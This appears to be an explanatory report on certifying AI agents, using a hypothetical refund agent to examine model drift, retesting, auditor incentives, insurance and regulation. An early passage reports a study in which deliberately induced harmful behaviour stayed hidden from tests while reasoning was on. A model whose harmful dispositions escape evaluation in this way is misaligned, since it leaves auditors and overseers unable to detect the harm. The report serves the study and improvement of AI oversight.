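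Reducing a model's reasoning to save money can expose a problem that earlier tests missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested only one small model and caused the damage deliberately. Still, a vendor that has its agent tested with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off shouldn't rely on the old result.

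### How often models change

OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the release of GPT-5.4 to 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 to 24 April, GPT-5.6 to 9 July, GPT-6 Astra to 3 September and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. A new release doesn't affect a vendor that uses a fixed version of an older model, but it can affect one that uses an *alias*, a name that the model's owner can point at a newer version at any time.

OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, though OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products. OpenAI released or updated it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An agent that used this alias and passed its tests on 1 June would have changed models twice before its next tests on 1 September. Google's auto-updated aliases also move to each new stable version, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

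A model's owner sometimes changes how the model behaves without changing its name. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that judges photographs of damaged coats might have made different and probably better decisions after the fix, but the vendor would have had to test it to be sure.

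A vendor can keep using an old model only until the model's owner withdraws it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models that the company retired between January and November 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, which is shorter than the three months between AIUC-1 tests. It announced on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and withdrew the model on 30 November. A vendor whose agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 and passed its tests on 1 September would have had to replace the model before the next tests on 1 December.

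OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It released the original GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026.

### Different behaviour under the same name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results for one OpenAI alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest", from August and October 2025. In each of 14 conversations, another model played a user drifting into delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. In August, the OpenAI model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion) as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back). In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse.

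The August results came from an earlier benchmark by one of the co-authors, so differences in procedure could have contributed. But GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, which makes that explanation less likely. The sample is small, and OpenAI deliberately changes which model this alias points to, so the study is better evidence against relying on aliases than evidence that fixed versions drift.

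*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader search for unannounced changes, covering 189 *endpoints*, each of which is one model offered by one company. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the company has changed something.

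Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four were to models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked some of the companies about the changes, but none confirmed them.

This monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for an hourly 100-question benchmark. However, the monitoring can't show whether the company replaced the model or only its hardware, or whether the agent will make more mistakes. It also needs the probabilities, which many companies don't provide, including OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra.

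The refund vendor can't easily find an answer in the model owner's safety documents either. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Technical limits don't fully explain this, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Six of the nine providers also had terms that could discourage independent testing, so a certifier may need permission to check.

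### When to test again

A scheme can require new tests on fixed dates, after a material change, or when monitoring detects something unusual.

Fixed test dates are the easiest to enforce because they don't depend on anyone admitting that something has changed. With tests every three months, a harmful change made at a random time goes untested for about six and a half weeks on average. If the change raises the refund agent's failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, a shop with 10,000 requests a quarter would make about 25 extra wrong refunds before the next tests, losing about $1,500 at $60 each. Monthly tests would reduce the average wait to about two weeks but cost three times as much.

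Testing after a material change can eliminate the wait if the vendor does it before customers get the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic "compatibility gates" that block a model update if it fails safety or performance checks. The refund vendor could use a fixed version of its model, test the replacement during the notice period and switch once it passes. But a gate can't stop changes the model's owner makes on its own servers, and the certifier depends on the vendor to report other changes.

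Someone also has to decide which changes are material. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts, and only disclosure after a change to a component, such as a filter or the instructions. Disclosure alone seems too weak for a certificate, because removing a filter could harm the shop more than replacing the model would.

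Monitoring can detect changes that nobody reports, including new kinds of customers and attacks, but only if it tracks the right data. Customers who get money they aren't owed rarely complain, so the shop would learn more from comparing refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods than from complaints. If the vendor does the monitoring, the certifier should agree with it in advance how large a discrepancy will trigger new tests. Otherwise, the vendor could explain away each alarm.

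These triggers work best together. Monitoring and change reports can prompt early tests, and fixed dates ensure that someone tests the agent even if monitoring and reporting both fail.

### Why a retest can miss the change

Testing the agent again may not reveal that its failure rate has risen. Two rounds of tests can give different results by chance even if the agent hasn't changed, so testers need a gap large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The probability of detecting a real change of a given size is the test's *power*, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

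If p₁ is the failure rate before the change and p₂ the rate after it, the number of independent tests needed in each round is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the formula gives about 4,700 tests in each round.

| Failure rate after the change (0.5% before) | Extra wrong refunds per quarter | Tests needed in each round |
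|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | About 4,700 |
| 2% | 150 | About 860 |
| 5% | 450 | About 200 |

A round of 900 tests is therefore enough to detect a quadrupling of the failure rate. It would detect a doubling only about one time in five, so a doubling has a fair chance of going unnoticed for the whole life of a 12-month certificate. Detecting a doubling reliably takes more tests when the tests are similar to one another. With 30 versions of each template and a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, testers would need about 46,000 tests per round instead of 4,700.

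Testers can improve their chances by using the same requests in both rounds, as Kaplan does. Differences in difficulty between requests then can't be mistaken for a change in the agent. In the best case, the changed agent fails on every request the old one failed on, plus another 0.5% of requests, and about 1,600 requests would be enough. In practice testers would need more, because a language model's response to the same request varies, and the certifier still needs some new requests to guard against tuning.

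Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much results vary by chance, and calculates how large a change the test could have missed. Certifiers should report this second figure, because without it a shop might take "no significant change" after 900 tests as evidence of stability when the failure rate could easily have doubled.

A single overall score can also obscure a change. In Kaplan's experiments, the harm was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour and would not have shown up in the average. A certifier could compare 20 kinds of request separately, but with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it should expect about one false alarm per round. To check an alarm, it could retest only that category with fresh requests.

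### Findings that lapse

A certificate usually has an expiry date, but the evidence behind it may stop applying much sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, recommends that each certification state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and how customers access the system, and define which changes require a new evaluation. If a condition no longer holds, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed it.

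The conditions for the refund agent might be:

- the agent runs on a named, fixed version of the model, with reasoning on;
- the payment software enforces the $100 limit;
- the agent can use only the order and payment tools;
- customers write in English.

If the vendor switches models in October, the measured failure rate lapses that day because nobody has measured the new version, though it may still be safe. The auditor's finding about the $100 limit remains valid because the payment software hasn't changed. If the certificate had only an expiry date, the shop would see it as valid both before and after the switch.

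It is hard to decide which changes should suspend a certificate. If every reworded instruction does, buyers will soon ignore suspensions, but if only a new model does, a vendor could remove a filter and keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification, and warn auditors not to overreact. Aviation and information security already have similar rules, but AI systems may change far more often than an aviation company's organisation does.

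They also recommend checking each part of a company as often as that part needs. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automatically monitor settings and live behaviour. This helps the shop only if it can see the certificate's current status, for example in a public register.

### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies. It has long required cloud companies to keep supplying evidence after certification. In June 2026 it replaced many of its rules. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, with some grace periods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

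Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a cloud company has to evaluate every potentially significant change and decide how to treat it:

- A change of certification class requires a new assessment.
- A *routine recurring* change, such as regular maintenance, follows its own set of rules.
- A *transformative* change requires 30 days' notice.
- Any other significant change is *adaptive*.

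FedRAMP used to require 30 days' notice of every significant change, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. New categories of change let companies make smaller changes sooner. Each company classifies its own changes, which gives it considerable discretion, but it has to keep records that an auditor can check.

Cloud companies also report their security incidents, or attest that they had none, and describe what they learned and plan to change. FedRAMP now generally uses the term "continuous monitoring" only for the work that companies and agencies do together using such information. Each agency decides for itself whether to keep using a service. If a company refuses an agency access to its certification data, the company has five business days to notify FedRAMP, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026).

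Much of this monitoring is easier than monitoring an AI agent. A program can check every hour whether a database is encrypted, and the answer is yes or no. Measuring the refund agent's failure rate to the same standard would take thousands of conversations. An AI scheme could copy FedRAMP's treatment of settings and incidents fairly directly, but it would still need to test behaviour separately.

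### The FDA's plans for changing medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for some changes before they make them. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application instead. In guidance on AI devices that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

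1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the performance that the new version has to reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new review. The planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn software that detects broken bones into software that detects tumours.

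The refund vendor could agree on a similar plan with its certifier, allowing it to move to a newer version of the same model if that version passes a specified test. If the new version failed, the vendor would keep the old one for as long as the model's owner offered it. Letting the agent approve payment by instalments would change the agent's intended use and require a new certification.

Such a plan fits the refund agent less well than a typical medical device. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A manufacturer that retrains its own image classifier on new scans can describe that change in advance, but the refund vendor doesn't know what the model's owner will change in the next model. The vendor therefore can't predict the risks as well and has to rely more on the final test. The manufacturer also runs the tests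 itself under an FDA plan, whereas combined certification would need an outsider to run them.

FedRAMP's approach is more useful for unforeseen changes, and the FDA's is more useful for changes the vendor can plan. An AI scheme could use both, but neither would reveal a change that the model's owner made without telling the vendor.

### The cost of staying current

Four rounds of 4,700 tests come to 18,800 conversations a year. A person who spent two minutes grading each one would need about 630 hours. Automatic grading takes less staff time, but the certifier still has to write new attacks and check the grader.

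These costs depend little on how many customers the vendor has. If a year of testing cost $80,000, the cost per customer would be $160 for a vendor with 500 customers and $16,000 for a vendor with five. Small vendors might avoid certification even if their agents were good. Vendors that build on the same model could share the cost of testing it, but each would still need tests of its own instructions and tools.

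Requiring a paid test after every change could also make agents less safe. A vendor that discovers a weakness might leave it unfixed until the certifier has time to test the fix. The scheme could instead let vendors release urgent fixes immediately and have them tested within, say, two weeks.

Certifying something that changes more slowly can reduce the burden. Drawing on cybersecurity, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit suggests looking at a constantly changing system as a whole instead of focusing too much on individual metrics. A finding that the vendor tests every release may stay true for a year, but the shop learns less from it than from a current failure rate.

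Revising the standard, as AIUC does every quarter, keeps the tests relevant but makes results harder to compare. Suppose the refund agent fails 2% of its tests in March and 3.5% in September, after a revision added harder attacks. The agent may have got worse, or it may have improved but faced harder tests. The certifier can check by also running the old tests in September. If the agent fails 1% of those, it has probably improved, unless the vendor tuned it to those tests.

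A buyer comparing two vendors can't easily rerun the tests, so each certificate should name the version of the standard and the dates of the tests. FedRAMP lists dated revisions under individual rules, so a buyer can see what has changed. It also sets deadlines for services that already have a certificate, including those certified by its older route (*Propelling Change*, 2026). The last grace periods end on 1 February 2028, when services that still don't comply will lose their certification. A similar deadline for each revision of an AI standard would limit how far two valid certificates could differ, though vendors would have to pay for the extra work.

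## Who pays the certifier, and who checks it?

The refund agent's vendor chooses and pays its auditor. This is practical because one certificate serves all 30 of the vendor's customers, whereas 30 shops commissioning their own audits would pay for much the same work 30 times. But it also means that the auditor's income depends on the company it is judging. If the auditor reports that 15% of malicious emails succeed against the agent, the vendor may hire someone else next year.

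Audits involve many small judgements, such as whether a missing approval counts as an exception, and an auditor can decide each one in the client's favour without lying. Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors need a good reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The risk of collapse deters bad audits only if they are likely to be discovered, and Andersen's were discovered too late for Enron's investors. An auditor may also profit from a reputation for leniency if clients want a lenient auditor.

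### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential. In the part of the system that the experiment covered, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator. The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees, and teams had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed inaccurate reports.

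Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees per audit (about $480 at the time), so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Together with the regulator, the researchers selected 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

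1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These *back-checks* were unannounced, and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

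Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

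With the four changes, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

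#### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that this happened because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

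The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few factories under the old system had very high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The high readings were probably genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

#### Which change mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

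Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Back-checks are a weak incentive while auditors can still win clients by being lenient, and without back-checks, auditors who are paid a higher fee can still take bribes.

#### From factories to AI agents

A certification scheme could copy most of this by assigning auditors and testers at random, collecting fees centrally, and sending a fifth of its agents to a second laboratory. Since two laboratories will think of different attacks, the second should also rerun the first one's attacks on the same version of the agent. If the first laboratory reported no failures in 500 attempts and the second found 15 with the same attacks, the gap would be hard to explain by chance or by differences in the attacks each laboratory devised.

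Gujarat's regulator also had power over the factories, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. A voluntary AI certifier can only withhold a certificate, so the refund vendor will care about an honest report mainly if shops read it and switch to another vendor.

### AIUC's many roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser considers these incentives the most important issue with the scheme, and compares them with those of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate. That model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

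The refund vendor's certification shows where conflicts of interest might arise. AIUC's team helps the vendor close the gaps in its safeguards, so a failed test a month later would reflect badly on AIUC's advice. A vendor that fails may not renew, and AIUC would lose the fee and a potential insurance customer. The auditor might notice that AIUC's tests were somewhat lenient, but it needs AIUC's approval to keep working under the scheme.

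Zeltser criticises the incentives but gives no example of AIUC certifying an agent that should have failed. One of those incentives may even favour AIUC's approach. If AIUC tests every agent itself, vendors can't shop around within the scheme for a lenient tester, as Gujarat's factories could for a lenient auditor. They can still shop around for an auditor, or choose a different scheme.

### Would a bad certificate cost AIUC money?

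AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified AI agents directly. This is a serious argument, but it depends on who pays the claims. An insurer keeps the premiums and pays for the losses, while an insurance agent or broker sells policies on an insurer's behalf for a commission and usually pays no claims. Zeltser reports that AIUC sells insurance but doesn't say which arrangement it uses, so the founders' reply is still unproven.

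The difference could be large. The table shows what AIUC would earn on average, ignoring its other costs, if the refund vendor paid it $50,000 a year for testing and certification, and $40,000 for a policy covering a single $1 million loss.

| Chance of a $1 million claim in a year | AIUC pays the claims | AIUC earns a 15% commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $70,000 | $56,000 |
| 6% | $30,000 | $56,000 |
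| 10% | −$10,000 | $56,000 |

If AIUC were paid on commission, it would earn the same from a dangerous AI agent as from a safe one, at least until the insurer noticed the claims and ended the partnership. Some insurers pay insurance agents a higher commission when claims are low, which would give AIUC a limited stake in keeping them low.

Even if AIUC paid every claim, it would make money by certifying the agent with a 6% risk, because it would lose $20,000 on the policy but earn $50,000 from the certification. Insurance makes AIUC stricter only if the expected losses are large compared with all the fees it earns from the client.

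The incentive also applies only to losses that the policy covers. If the vendor buys a certificate but no insurance, AIUC faces no claims. A policy may exclude small losses, such as a shop's $1,500 in wrong refunds, or cap the payout on large ones. The shop should ask which company pays the claims, what share AIUC pays, and whether AIUC's income drops when claims rise. Without those answers, it shouldn't treat the insurance as a check on AIUC's testing.

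### Four possible remedies

The table compares four proposals with the Gujarat reform.

| Remedy | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | What does a lenient assessor risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Chance | Central fund | Lower pay after a back-check |
| Outside accreditation | Vendor | Vendor | Losing accreditation |
| Oversight body | Vendor | Vendor | Fines or a ban |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees | Losing accreditation |
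| Compulsory insurance | Vendor chooses an insurer | Vendor, through the premium | Insurer has to pay the claims |

#### Outside accreditation

A national accreditation body could assess AIUC and its auditors, so that their standing no longer depended on AIUC's own claims. Accreditation might also force AIUC to stop advising the vendors it certifies, just as ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers of management systems from advising the organizations they certify.

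The main objection is that accreditors need standards to check against. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that technical standards for AI assurance are still limited in number and scope. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory follows its own procedure for testing refund agents, but if no standard sets how many attacks are enough, it has little basis for objecting to 60. The vendor also still chooses and pays the assessor. Official certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from inventing readings.

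#### An auditor of auditors

An oversight body goes further by inspecting the assessors' work and punishing bad work. In 2002 the United States created one for audits of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It decides who may perform these audits, investigates audit firms and sets fines. A similar body for AI could reopen the refund agent's file, read the failed conversations and ask why the auditor accepted them.

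But oversight of this kind still lets the client hire its own auditor. Three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule that would have made companies change auditors regularly, but it was not adopted. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Every auditor has a reason to be lenient, and an overseer has to catch the lenient ones one at a time. An overseer of AI auditors would also have to compete with the laboratories for people who can judge the tests.

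#### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies would finance the system through opt-in fees. Of the four remedies, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform, because the audited company would no longer pick its auditor.

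Voluntary participation is the weak point. A developer that expects a bad report has the most to gain from staying out, so the clearinghouse might mainly audit careful companies. Congress could make participation compulsory, but that would give the clearinghouse more power over the industry and make political interference more tempting. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies and that partisan influence on them is growing.

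Assigning auditors wouldn't guarantee good work on its own either, because an auditor who gets the job however good their work is may do as little as possible. Gujarat used back-checks and bonuses to prevent this.

A private scheme owner wouldn't need to wait for Congress. AIUC could collect the audit fees itself and pick each auditor at random from those qualified to examine that kind of agent. Vendors would then no longer choose their auditors, but AIUC would still have its own interest in the result.

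#### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues for compulsory insurance. It criticises proposals for governments to license private *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) to certify AI developers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than regulators do, and that competition will keep their standards high and up to date. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who would therefore compete for the developers' approval.

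If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would stake their own money on their risk assessments. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk to win a client would have to pay for the mistake, whereas a lenient auditor may never have to.

This works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to price, such as wrong refunds, and less well for disasters. If a policy is capped at $10 million and an accident causes $1 billion in damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss and has little reason to spend much on preventing the rest. Insurers also have few past claims to use in estimating such risks. They may protect themselves with higher premiums and exclusions instead of better tests. Harms that nobody can sue over wouldn't cost them anything.

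### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor and an independent committee of the board.

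The third layer, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The assessor must determine whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. A SOC 2 Type 2 report addresses a similar question. An assessor could answer it partly by testing the models, but the wording doesn't require measuring how they behave.

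In early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

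Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality reviews.

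Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may assess. The criticism is still correct about the accord's text. But requiring accreditation could exclude evaluators such as METR, which takes no payment from the companies it examines and is arguably more independent of them than a commercial auditor is.

Desai also says an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. The same article calls the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC a promising step. Schellman audits for AIUC-1, and AIUC advises the vendors it certifies, so Desai's point applies to that scheme too.

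### State laws in the US

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, lists measures from three states in 2026:

- **Illinois** requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year. The law, SB 315, also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.
- **Virginia** directed a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. A bill could follow in early 2027.
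- **California** will have a register of AI auditors under AB 1405, which bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits.

Only the Illinois law requires anyone to be audited. California's register may matter more to the refund vendor, because the ban, as the Coalition describes it, isn't limited to audits of frontier models. Registration gives the state a way to find and remove bad auditors, though it doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

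The status of a second Californian bill, SB 813, is less clear. AI Frontiers says that one version, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed. The Transparency Coalition, writing later, lists SB 813 among the measures enacted in 2026, but the bill it describes asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers. Legislators may have rewritten the bill and dropped the protection.

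Connecticut has also created a pilot programme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company in court without shielding it completely. This gives companies more reason to seek a lenient certifier, so the state's supervision of the IVOs will be important. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

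### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK has started with the people who do assurance work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though specialist third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. The government promised to bring together a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession, draw up a skills framework, and set up a fund for new assurance methods.

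According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the department considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting assurance firms. It gave priority to the first and left the other two for later. ICAEW explains that the UK Accreditation Service would accredit the firms.

This order makes sense while technical standards are scarce, since people can learn to test AI systems before anyone agrees on a pass mark. But it doesn't change who pays the auditor. A well-qualified auditor who fails the refund agent can lose the client as easily as an unqualified one, and the auditor's employer may object. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so it is unclear whether or when accreditation of firms will follow.

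## Do certified products and organisations do better?

The rules on who may audit, and who pays, matter mainly if certificates go together with fewer failures. Suppose a study found that certified refund agents made about half as many wrong refunds as uncertified ones. There are three possible explanations:

- *Effect:* certification improved the agents, for example because testers found weaknesses and vendors fixed them.
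- *Selection:* vendors whose agents were already good were more likely to get certificates.
- *Counting:* whoever compiled the figures counted failures more generously for certified agents.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between certified and uncertified products. In a hypothetical market, 50 careful vendors have agents that wrongly pay 1% of requests, and 50 careless vendors have agents that wrongly pay 3%. If 40 of the careful vendors and 10 of the careless ones get certificates, the certified agents average 1.4% and the uncertified ones 2.6%. The certified group's error rate is 46% lower, even though certification didn't change any of the agents.

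The shop could still use such a certificate, because a certified vendor is more likely to be careful. But a vendor that wants to know whether certification would make its agent safer, or a government considering making certification compulsory, needs evidence that certification itself improves safety. If the gap comes only from counting, the certificate is no use to any of them.

### A study that could tell them apart

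The most convincing design is a lottery. Researchers would take 200 vendors that want a certificate, certify 100 chosen at random this year and certify the rest next year. Because all 200 applied and chance decided the order, selection couldn't explain a difference between the groups. An outsider would then grade a random sample of live conversations from every vendor without knowing which were certified, so the results wouldn't depend on how vendors count their own failures. The Gujarat experiment used a similar lottery to compare two ways of organising audits, rather than to compare audited factories with unaudited ones.

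Weaker designs can help where a lottery isn't possible. Researchers can compare how much certified and uncertified vendors improve over a year, though vendors may apply just when they are improving anyway. They can compare vendors that barely passed with vendors that barely failed, if the scheme has a numerical pass mark and keeps records of failures. They can also study companies that sought a certificate only because a customer or a law required one.

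None of the evidence below comes from a lottery.

### Energy Star before outside testing

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and later brought in the Department of Energy (DOE). Manufacturers of most kinds of product used to get the label by reporting their own efficiency figures.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether Energy Star would certify fake products. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how GAO investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, as well as a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of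 a small generator and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater.

Only 4 of the 20 products needed verification by an independent body. Officials followed up on the outside evidence for two of these, a fan and a light bulb, and rejected both as a result. For the third, an air cleaner, they asked whether it met a required safety standard and accepted a reply by email that it did. The fourth, a string of lights, got no answer. Three decisions are very few, but they suggest that a rule requiring outside evidence works only if someone checks that the evidence exists.

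GAO's test showed that a manufacturer could get the label by lying, but it didn't measure how many labelled products on sale were inefficient. For *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), the EPA Office of Inspector General bought two units each of 60 labelled models of DVD and audio equipment, computer monitors and printers. A government laboratory found that 118 of the 120 units met the standard, and the two failures were printers of the same model. Most manufacturers in these categories had evidently told the truth, even though hardly anyone was checking their claims.

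The inspectors also tested 30 unlabelled units, and 18 of them (60%) met the standard, compared with 98% of labelled units. The label therefore carried some information, but less than buyers might have assumed, given that EPA typically set its standards to recognise the most efficient quarter of products. The 60% is a rough figure because the sample covered only 15 unlabelled models, which the inspectors did not pick at random.

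A certifier of refund agents could make the same mistake. If 98% of certified agents stay below a 2% error rate, the shop should ask what share of uncertified agents also stay below that rate.

### Energy Star after the switch

Third-party certification became compulsory for the ENERGY STAR label on 1 January 2011, according to GAO. An EPA-recognised laboratory now has to test a product, and an independent certifier has to approve the results, before the manufacturer can use the label. Certifiers also buy and retest products already on sale, and a model that fails loses the label. According to ENERGY STAR, the minimum they must retest ranges from 5% to 20% of models, depending on the category, and the brand owner pays.

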